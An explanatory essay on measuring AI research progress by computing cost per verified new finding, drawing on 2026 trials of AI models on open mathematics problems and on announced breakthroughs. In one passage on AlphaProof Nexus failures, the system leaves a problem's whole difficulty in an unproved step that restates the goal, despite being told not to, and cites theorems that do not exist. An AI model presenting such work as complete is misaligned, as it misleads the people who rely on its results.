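# Dollars per novel finding as a measure for forecasting research automation

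## What the ratio counts, and what a forecast asks of it

Dollars per novel finding is the money spent on computation for AI research divided by the number of new, verified results. A steady fall in this figure might show when machines will take over research from people, but the figure depends on which spending is counted. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for $247 of computing, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with the model, which solved five problems. That is at least $44,000 per solved problem, nearly 180 times the cost of the $247 proof.

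### Three ways to count the spending

Both figures are correct. The $247 is a successful-run cost, which covers only the run that found the proof. The $44,000 is an all-attempts cost, which is the computing cost of every run, including failures, divided by the number of verified findings. A full cost adds checking, human labour and, where stated, a share of the cost of developing the model.

The successful-run cost is the easiest to report and the least useful for planning, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proof-finding system, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. For its detailed cost comparison, the team ran several versions of the system on those nine problems after they had been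 solved. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out the full cost of discovery, because the system first had to work through all 353. If a failed search cost only as much as a successful one, the all-attempts cost would be about 39 times the successful-run cost (353 divided by 9). Failed searches probably cost more, since each could run to a cap of 3,000 rounds.

Failures can be just as numerous outside mathematics. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), on a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning papers, reports that about one in ten ideas worked. It also cites a larger project, DeepScientist, which produced 21 genuine innovations from some 5,000 ideas, or about one in 240.

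Software engineers have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend tracking cost per accepted result, because cost per request doesn't show how much output was rejected. The recommended measure is close to a full cost because it includes human review and rework.

### Average spend divided by success rate

When attempts are alike, a simple identity connects the all-attempts cost to the odds of success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait for a first success is 1/*p* attempts, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Therefore:

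expected cost per finding = average spend per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $300 and works one time in fifty, a finding costs $15,000 on average. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) named this quantity and used it to compare language models on questions with known answers. Halving the price of an attempt lowers the ratio by exactly as much as doubling the chance of success, so a falling ratio alone doesn't show whether models got better or just cheaper.

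The identity also fits discovery less well than it fits exam questions, because a discovery counts only once, however many times a model repeats it. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the Erdős problems in all six of its attempts, which together count as one novel finding. A given model may also have a success rate of zero on some problems, in which case retrying won't help. Over a mixed set of problems, the identity still correctly describes money already spent, but it is a poor guide to what the next finding will cost.

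The ratio is undefined before the first success because the denominator is zero. Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity in that case and treat it as a proper signal that the model cannot do the job. That conclusion is too strong for open problems. Four of the five models that Epoch AI tested solved nothing, which shows that success is rare at the budget they had, not that it is impossible. Erol and colleagues keep their wider measure finite by having a human expert step in wherever the models fail, assuming that a qualified expert nearly always gets the answer. That assumption doesn't hold for open problems, which experts have already failed to solve.

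The ratio is undefined until the first finding, which turns it into an ordinary number, and a second finding soon after can cut it in half. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, similarly notes in a catalogue of ability measures that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only for a model that can reach it. METR also sees some reason to believe that new models can achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have achieved at any price. This limits the ratio's use as a warning sign, because cost data that begin only once a model has an ability cannot show beforehand that the ability is coming.

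### Whose dollars

Most published costs use API (application programming interface) prices, which are what companies charge outside users for each unit of text their models read or write. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific work, priced 203 tasks for each of eight models this way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on quality, with 75.8 and 75.6 points out of 100, but one cost 39 cents per task and the other $1.34. These costs are upper bounds, because the logs did not record the discounts that companies give for text a model has recently processed.

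The company's own cost of running the model is a different number, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing allows a rough bound on it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion and computing costs at $5.6 billion. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that those costs include training new models as well as serving customers, so serving customers must have taken less than 48 cents of computing per dollar of sales, averaged over everything the company sold.

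The relation also changes over time. Lorica puts revenue per dollar of computing at about 40 cents in early 2025. According to the investor research site Sacra, it later reached $2.08, then fell to $1.72 by the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra cautions that the figure does not establish a gross margin. Still, changes this large, like the fall in list prices, are a reason not to treat a dollar at API prices as a fixed amount of computation.

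A company that runs its own unreleased model pays no API price, so it has to put a value on its hardware use instead. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that one component of their system uses 27.5 hours per problem on Google's own chips, which they value at $60.

The cost per finding also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated tries. In the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, copies of a language model write proofs, submit them to an automatic checker, read the error messages and try again. The most elaborate version uses the same main model but adds a specialised proving program and a shared pool of partial proofs, which cheaper models rank. The elaborate version was two to five times cheaper than the simple one on two of the problems, but about half as cost-efficient on the others in the comparison. A cost per finding therefore describes a model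 together with its scaffold, and a better scaffold can lower it without a new model.

### What counts as a finding

A finding is novel if it was not publicly known before, so a claim that is new to the model that produced it but already known in the field does not count. A finding is a candidate until it passes a stated check, such as a proof checker, expert referees, confirmation by a software project's maintainers, or a replication. After that it is verified. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) rightly treats novelty, importance and validity as separate judgments.

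Mathematics has the cleanest check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes the argument as code, and the computer accepts it only if every step follows. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so someone still has to make sure that statement is the intended one. Rewriting a question in such a language is called formalization, and it is prone to ordinary mistakes. For two Erdős problems, Lean accepted proofs from AlphaProof Nexus that relied on one technical meaning of "density". The team then amended the problems to use a different meaning, and the system solved those versions too.

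Lean cannot check whether a result is new. When AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, people had to review them by hand to confirm that nobody had already proved them. Novelty is even harder to judge in the empirical sciences. *Kosmos* (2025) presents a system that reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours per run, and lists seven discoveries. Three of them reproduce findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system had not opened during its run, and four were new to the literature. Counting all seven gives a cost per finding a little over half of what counting only the four would give. The unpublished findings could arguably count as novel, since the public did not know them either.

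Even once novelty and validity are settled, a proof, a software flaw and a drug candidate differ too much to count as the same unit. A correct proof is finished. A software flaw is a fact about one program, and may endanger millions of users or nobody. A drug candidate is a guess about a molecule, with most of the expense still ahead, so counting candidates as findings would make medicine look cheaper than it is. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) puts the cost of a single false positive at an experimental slot worth thousands of dollars. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the cost of generating another hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physically testing it stays the same.

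Findings within a single field also differ in significance and difficulty. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues the Erdős problems, picked only 68 of the roughly 650 unsolved ones for Epoch AI as both significant and difficult. Many of the rest never attracted much attention. A system that works on the neglected problems will have a lower cost per finding, and Yang and colleagues warn that choosing trivial unknowns can make a system look cheap without making it better at discovery.

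### Relatives of the measure

Nobody appears to have proposed a measure called "dollars per novel finding". It has to be assembled from separate cost reports that were written for other purposes and differ in what they include. The nearest published formula comes from Yang and colleagues, who divide validated progress in knowledge by total cost. They call the formula conceptual and ask for computing, money, human time and risk to be listed separately, because these cannot substitute for one another. Unlike their formula, dollars per novel finding reduces progress in knowledge to a count of findings, which makes it simple enough to calculate but also easy to distort.

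Chemists have a more careful relative. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out, and *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes to score such laboratories by the information they gain per unit of cost:

return on experiment = information gained ÷ audited cost

Information here means a reduction in the uncertainty of the laboratory's predictive model. This can be a smaller average variance in the model's predictions, a drop in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty), or better predictions for data the model has not seen. The ratio compares this information with the resources used, which include time, reagents, money and environmental impact as well as computing. Laboratories can report each resource separately, or combine them into one number if they state the weights. They must first report how well the model's stated uncertainty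 matches its actual errors, because an overconfident model would seem to have learned a great deal.

Return on experiment differs from dollars per novel finding mainly in how it treats failure. A reaction that doesn't work, but marks the boundary of where a method applies, raises the return on experiment. Under dollars per novel finding, the same reaction usually only adds to the cost, even if it saves the next team a month. To credit such failures, the chemical measure needs a predictive model with computable uncertainty, and nobody has an agreed equivalent for a proof of an open conjecture.

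### From a falling ratio to a forecast

A year-after-year fall in a field's ratio can help forecast when AI will automate research only if the standard for a finding stays constant. That standard is hard to hold constant because solvers tend to take the easy problems first. The remaining problems are harder, so the cost per finding can rise while the models improve. If solvers then move to a fresh set of easier problems, the cost falls again even if the models haven't improved.

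Spending records also have to be complete. Epoch AI observes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. METR (2026) finds that reports of AI contributions to hard optimization problems are biased towards successes. This bias would distort a trend only to a limited extent if it stayed constant, but there is no reason to expect that it will. A company that began to publish its failures would appear to have become less efficient.

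The hardest requirement is to link cheaper findings to a reduced need for human researchers. Tsoukalas and colleagues state that they do not intend their dollar figures to compare AI with human mathematical labour. People also did much of the work around their proofs by choosing the problem sets, checking the formal statements and reviewing the results. If cheap hypotheses accumulate faster than laboratories can test them, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts, demand for people who can run experiments could go up.

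METR has proposed a measure that addresses this question more directly, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which AI agents and human researchers achieve the same improvement on a problem. Below that budget, agents achieve more than humans for the same money, and above it they achieve less. To estimate the horizon, METR needs a problem where progress comes in regular steps and is easy to verify, and where the cost of human progress is known. Much of science fails at least one of these conditions. Unlike the cost per finding, the horizon captures the fact that agents currently do well on small budgets but run out of ideas on large ones. METR argues that if agents stayed ahead at every budget across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions. The cost per finding could fall for years before then, just because agents were getting cheaper at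 the small jobs they could already do.

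## Open mathematics problems attempted on a fixed budget

Calculating an all-attempts cost requires a list of every problem the system tried, which announcements of mathematical breakthroughs rarely include. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Four trials in 2026 drew on public lists of problems, limited how long a model could keep trying, and reported failures as well as successes. Two of them set the limit in dollars, using an attempt budget, which is the most that one run may spend on one problem. The cost figures range from about a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. Much of that spread comes from the choice of problems and the choice of which runs to count in the cost, which have little to do with the models.

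### Nine statements, seven problems

The earliest trial is the AlphaProof Nexus run of May 2026, which solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements for a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted every Erdős statement that contributors had by then written in Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Nobody had picked these statements for their interest. Some are parts of the same problem, and others are variants from the commentary on Bloom's website.

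Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements to seven problems and found that AlphaProof Nexus had unambiguously resolved four of them. The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means, and one reading is still open. The system settled two of the three parts of the sixth and only a variant of the seventh, so both problems remain open. With four solutions instead of nine, the all-attempts cost would be about 88 times the successful-run cost rather than 39, even if failed searches cost no more than successful ones.

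Problem 125, open since 1996, is one of the clear cases. It concerns the sums of two whole numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums always make up some minimum share above zero of the whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't, by showing that the share they cover up to certain very large numbers gets as close to zero as one likes. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very near powers of 4.

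Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested how much of their system was necessary. They compared the full system with a basic version, built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two intermediate versions. One of these added only AlphaProof, the specialised proving program, to the basic version, and the other added only the shared pool of partial proofs. The team calculated the cost of each success by adding up the cost of all the copies running in parallel until the first one finished. The basic version solved all nine statements, though at a higher cost on the hardest. This surprised the team, which had chosen the full system because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. But the test included only statements that the full system had solved, so the basic version could not solve any that the full one had missed.

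Using cheaper models did not lower the cost per finding. Two smaller Gemini models, running in the basic version, solved none of the nine problems, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. Like the headline figure, the four-way comparison excludes the cost of finding the tractable statements among the 353.

The team then read the best partial proofs from a sample of the failures. The system often left the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved step that restated the goal in slightly different words, even after the team told it not to. It also relied on supposedly established theorems that turned out not to exist. Lean rejects such proofs automatically, but in a trial that accepted ordinary prose, a mathematician would have had to find the gap.

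### Small conjectures at $50 each

The same team tried AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences whose contributors often add guesses about them. Google's Gemini, told to avoid trivial or famous questions, had picked 500 from a pool of 2,649, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492, or 9%.

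Three months later, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on the same 492 conjectures. The models used a simple scaffold with a command line, a text editor, some mathematical software and a tool that displays the remaining time and money. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

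One of the conjectures is that if each of the squares 1², 2², and so on up to *n*² is divided by *n*, the remainders add up to at most (*n*² − 1)/2. A model proved it for $86 in a later run with a higher cap, using fairly advanced number theory.

The average cost per resolved conjecture was $6 for GPT-5.5, $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 for Claude Opus 4.8. The AlphaProof Nexus team told Adamczewski that its own average on these conjectures was roughly $10. The number of solved conjectures therefore more than tripled while the cost of a successful run stayed about the same, so tracking only that cost would have missed the progress.

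Failures change the picture. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures, and each failure could use up its whole $50. If all of them did, the all-attempts cost was:

(147 × $10 + 345 × $50) ÷ 147 ≈ $127

This is an upper limit, but probably a close one, because a run normally ended only when a proof was accepted or the budget ran out. The same calculation gives roughly $150 for GPT-5.5 and $190 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Claude Opus 4.8 goes from the most expensive of the three models to the cheapest.

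Cost per finding also depends on the size of the cap. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points, or about 49 of the 492 conjectures, for each tenfold increase in spending. Raising the cap from $5 to $50 would therefore add about 49 solutions, but it would also add $45 of spending on each of the 345 conjectures that stay unsolved, or about $15,500 in total. That is more than $300 for each additional solution, while the average over all solutions is at most $127. A model can look more efficient merely because it was given less to spend, so costs per finding are comparable only at similar caps.

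Adamczewski also ran a random subset of 100 conjectures at $200 per attempt. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, only a few points ahead of the previous generation of models. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate scaffold made a difference.

Some of the resolved conjectures are probably not findings. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) used an AI system's translations of the conjectures into Lean without rechecking them. When Adamczewski presented the results to a mailing list of OEIS enthusiasts, they found errors within hours. One supposed disproof rested on a mix-up between two sequences. Another refuted a claim about positive integers by using zero, which the Lean version mistakenly allowed. Each had cost about a dollar or less. Adamczewski advised the list to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled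 for under $5. GPT-5.5's solutions averaged $6, so many of them presumably fall below that threshold.

A problem mistranslated into Lean is usually easier to settle than the real one, so false findings raise the count and lower the average cost per finding. Checking the proofs again does little to remove them. When Adamczewski ran Claude Opus 4.8's proofs through a second checker, the total fell only from 147 to 144, because most mistranslated statements are still valid Lean.

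Even the correct solutions are hard to value. One contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most have received little attention. The $127 is best read as the price of settling a question that perhaps nobody had seriously tried to answer.

### One set of results, three prices

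In September 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems picked by Bloom. Mathematicians had tried hard to solve most of them. Bloom picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre as of August 2026.

Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access, and only a complete Lean proof or disproof counted as a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four models, including Claude Fable 5, the best performer on the OEIS subset, solved none. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard problems with known answers, so a high score on such a test is a poor guide to the cost of solving an open problem.

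One of the two solutions was a proof of problem 126, which is about how many different primes must divide the product of the sums of all pairs of *n* different whole numbers. GPT-6 Astra proved that as *n* grows, the number of primes eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*. The proof took 16 hours and cost $247. The other solution was a disproof of problem 74, which is about infinite networks. It took 15 hours and cost $218.

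Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the scaffold, and the model solved three more problems. The same results therefore support three different prices:

| Spending counted | Total | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful run | $47 to $1,384 | 1 | $47 to $1,384 |
| The benchmark run | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
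| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The lowest and highest prices differ by a factor of more than 900. GPT-6 Astra had 14 successful runs, and in nine of them it solved a problem that it also solved in another run. The 14 runs cost about $4,600 altogether, or 2% of the total. Much of the rest went on 172 attempts at 56 conjectures, which the model tried two to five times each without solving any.

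The cost of a successful run varies widely even for a single problem. The six disproofs of problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, with the same model but somewhat different scaffolds. Reporting only the cheapest run would give a figure almost six times lower than the cost of the most expensive one.

The middle figure, $10,000, is Adamczewski and Bloom's expected cost of a solution, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem. It is the spend per attempt, $300, divided by the success rate, 3%. It is the fairest of the three prices for comparing models, since every problem had one attempt under the same rules. But it is based on only two successes. One more would have lowered it to about $6,700, and one fewer would have raised it to $20,000.

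Spending beyond the benchmark run solved fewer problems per dollar. About $200,000 more added three problems, at about $67,000 each, partly because the benchmark run had already solved the two that were easiest for GPT-6 Astra. The model solved those two again in every later attempt, but it solved the harder ones less reliably or at higher cost. It solved two of them in only one of three attempts, and four of its successful runs cost more than $300.

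#### The price correction

GPT-6 Astra solved a third problem during the benchmark run, but the solution didn't count because of its cost. Epoch AI was testing a pre-release version, and OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so the software metered usage at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

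Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated each attempt at the real prices and kept only solutions that had cost at most $300. This removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405 but would have been well within the limit at the old prices. The score, like the cost, therefore depends on a company's price list. The recalculation also can't correct for the effect of the budget display on the model's work. When the model had really spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left, which may have affected how it used its budget.

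Problem 1 was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Erdős posed it in 1931, at 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some of these sets have a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

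The correction also affects the cost per finding. The total of about $20,000 matches 68 attempts at the intended $300 each. At real prices, the actual run must have cost about $37,000, since 65 attempts cost at least $545 each. It produced three solutions, including problem 1, at about $12,000 each. That is close to $10,000, so the extra spending produced solutions at only a slightly worse rate. With so few successes, though, this could easily be chance.

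#### Later solutions

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, two months after the first results. The count covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and includes many from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. This pace suggests that the 3% result was specific to one model, scaffold and budget, and was a poor guide to how many of these problems AI could solve. The count doesn't extend the cost series because it doesn't include what the solvers spent.

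### A random sample of new conjectures

Bloom chose problems for their importance, and Gemini chose the OEIS conjectures partly because they seemed suitable for automated proof. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead used a random sample. They built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, and used language models to filter out those that no longer seemed open. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each.

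GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the sample first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro attempted the problems left unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro attempted those that still remained. The later models received the earlier attempts as notes. A mathematician on a budget might work in roughly the same way, saving the most expensive model for the problems that need it.

The models proposed 125 resolutions, of which 70 were counterexamples and 55 were proofs:

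| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Candidate resolutions | Median cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | $1.71 |

The first pass cost more than the second because the model read the whole paper and typically searched the web 18 times per conjecture. In the second pass, it had only the conjecture, its context and the earlier attempt. Medians can't be added into a total, so the study gives no exact cost per candidate, but at the median prices, a conjecture that went through all three passes cost about $3.

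That is far less than the $10,000 for FrontierMath Erdős, but no expert has verified these candidate findings. Each resolution went to a new instance of the model that produced it for review, and 84% passed. Jenne and colleagues point out that the solver and reviewer may make the same mathematical errors, and warn against treating the numbers as rates of newly solved problems.

Many candidates would add little even if they are correct. In the first two passes, the AI reviewers classed about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review as "off-the-shelf", meaning that any specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The mathematicians who wrote those conjectures had very likely meant to exclude such cases. These counterexamples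 can help fix a conjecture's wording, but they leave the intended question open.

At least nine of the proofs addressed conjectures already settled in a later preprint or a revision of the original paper, although three of the nine included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results. The filtering missed these cases, which shows how hard it is to establish novelty even with access to the papers.

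The last pass did better, with reviewers judging that five of its six counterexamples required a non-obvious modification of known examples. This fits the pattern in OEIS Open, where the cheapest solutions were the most suspect. Jenne and colleagues also suggest that so many conjectures were resolved so easily because mathematicians sometimes publish conjectures that nobody has yet tried to prove, or on which they expect quick progress. A random sample of published conjectures therefore includes many that were never very hard.

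### Significance, formalization and the choice of questions

A fixed list makes it possible to count failures, but a cost per solution still treats all solutions as equal. The Open Problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* partly addresses this by having the mathematicians who contribute problems rate each one, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Reports could then give separate costs for minor results and major advances, which would be more informative than a single average. The ratings are subjective, but they are set before anyone knows which problems AI will solve.

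Open Problems uses small checking programs instead of Lean. One problem, for example, is to find a polynomial with a particular symmetry. Nobody has found one, but a computer can quickly test any proposal. Most open questions don't fit this format because they require a general proof. Some of the listed problems may have no solution, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate of 10 to 40%. Money spent on those can never produce a finding. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this waste because a model can earn credit by disproving a false conjecture.

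A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on a known theorem that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI reports that one 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Proofs in prose are much cheaper to produce. In an October 2026 test by First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten research problems correctly for $36 in total, though these problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages and experts had to grade the answers. The costs in FrontierMath Erdős therefore include both finding a proof and translating it into Lean. Translation should become cheaper as Lean's library grows, which would lower the cost per finding even if models got no better at mathematics.

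Published solutions create a similar problem. A model that has seen a proof in its training data could reproduce it for very little money, which would make discovery look much cheaper than it is. This hasn't affected FrontierMath Erdős so far, because no model Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions came after that. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before the cutoff. But that could eventually remove the 17 solved so far and leave newer models with a harder list than GPT-6 Astra faced.

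None of the four trials measured the ability to find good questions. People posed the conjectures, and the price of a solution did not include that work. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this a serious omission because finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results used in a larger proof) is "often much more difficult than proving them". In a live research project, mathematicians have to work out for themselves which lemmas they need.

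In 1996 Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, produced a conjectured bound on the number of endpoints in certain tree-shaped networks. AlphaProof Nexus proved it 30 years later, in work separate from the trial on the 353 Erdős statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues see this as a hint that AI could eventually both pose and prove conjectures.

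## Announced mathematical breakthroughs and their stated costs

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 came from announcements, not from trials on a fixed list of problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) makes four complaints about such evidence: people announce successes but not failures, they often omit the number of attempts and the computing used, outsiders can't tell how much people guided the model, and outsiders can't tell how much the answer overlapped with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, and they built FrontierMath Erdős to address this.

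An announced proof shows that success is possible but not how often it happens, much like a medical case report of one patient's recovery.

The complaint about earlier literature has a precedent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then in charge of science at OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found published papers that Bloom, who runs the catalogue, didn't know about. This was useful but produced no novel findings.

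### Ten results for about $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. One was whether every group (the mathematical description of a set of symmetries) is "sofic", which roughly means that shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic until Astra constructed one. Another result settled Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates.

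In its only sentence on the cost, OpenAI states that the tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) needed to find the solutions would cost "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates", meaning the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the total for all the results, or about $200 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported the $2,000 as the limit for each problem, which would make the results up to ten times as expensive.

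The $2,000 appears to cover only the search for the arguments. According to OpenAI, people afterward worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts (249 pages, according to SiliconANGLE), and the model then wrote the proofs in Lean.

The figure almost certainly excludes the cost of failed attempts too. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. These apparently included some of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Brown and argues that the price should include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Two critical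 updates re: Astra and mathematics*, calls this "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI may also have solved more than ten problems, since it describes the ten results as "a selection".

Later prices support the reading that the $2,000 covers only successful runs. At GPT-6 Astra's API prices, which are about twice Sol's, the same tokens would cost about $400 per result. The 14 successful runs that Epoch AI recorded with GPT-6 Astra cost about $330 on average. The comparison is rough because those runs were on different problems and included writing the Lean proofs. But if the $400 also covered failed runs, almost no runs could have failed.

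How much failed attempts add to the cost depends on the success rate. The only figure available is a guess, from a comment at the newsletter Understanding AI, that OpenAI solved no more than 1 to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If a failure cost as much as a success, each result would have cost $4,000 at Sol's prices with a 5% success rate and $20,000 with a 1% rate, including failed attempts. The ten results together would have cost between $40,000 and $200,000. Failures may have cost as little as successes, because Brown also said that OpenAI hadn't spent a lot on each problem.

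### Half the list again within a day

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, a model already available to the public. It solved five within 24 hours. According to Alpöge's posts, which Mowshowitz quotes, Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access and with precautions against leaks. Alpöge thought the two models had found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so Fable is unlikely to have copied the other four solutions. Fable and Sol also both proved in ordinary chat windows that non-sofic groups exist, a result that was not among Alpöge's five.

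Fable had been available before the announcement, but people now knew which conjectures to try. Suppose an attempt costs $200 and a model can solve one open conjecture in fifty. A solution then costs $10,000 on average. On a list where the model can solve half the conjectures, a solution costs $400, although the model and its prices are the same. OpenAI had paid for the search that produced such a list, and Alpöge got the list for free. The cost of the rerun is therefore weak evidence of what the original discoveries cost.

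Knowing which problem to try isn't always enough. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of one of the ten results, which concerns a class of two-player quantum games. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger form, and it made little progress. Such failures usually go unreported, and this one came to light only because Astra succeeded.

The rerun also makes it less clear whether a new model made these results cheap. OpenAI published no comparison with Sol on the same problems, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have run one. Marcus suspects that the real advance was finding out which problems suited this kind of search. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the list that Bloom chose in advance for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under the standard limits and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Still, at least half of the August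 results didn't require Astra. A chart of costs by model would therefore show a sudden drop in August, even though part of the ability already existed and had not been used.

### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

Two earlier breakthroughs came with even less information about cost. The first, in May, concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

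OpenAI (2026) announced the proof without giving its cost. The proof came out of a test on "a collection of Erdős problems", whose size OpenAI didn't state. After verifying the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the same problem with different amounts of computing. Because a model had already solved that problem once, these success rates are bound to be higher than the rates across the whole collection.

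Outsiders tried to estimate the missing cost figure. The headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026) gives a price of under $1,000, but the article calls the figure speculation. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) estimated the cost from the length of the model's reasoning. OpenAI had published a summary of the reasoning that ran to about 120 pages, and Rybin assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, which is at most 2 million tokens. That many tokens would cost $100 at $50 per million, the highest running cost Rybin knew of, or $540 at the API price of GPT-5.5 Pro.

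The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out any parallel attempts that OpenAI discarded. Rybin also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about one in 250 minor open problems on the first try. At $540 per try, each solution would cost about $135,000, although a try at a minor problem may well cost less.

The unit distance proof also shows how hard it is to judge overlap with earlier literature. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, wrote a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They trace crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work by other mathematicians. The result was still new, because nobody had used those ideas to answer Erdős's question.

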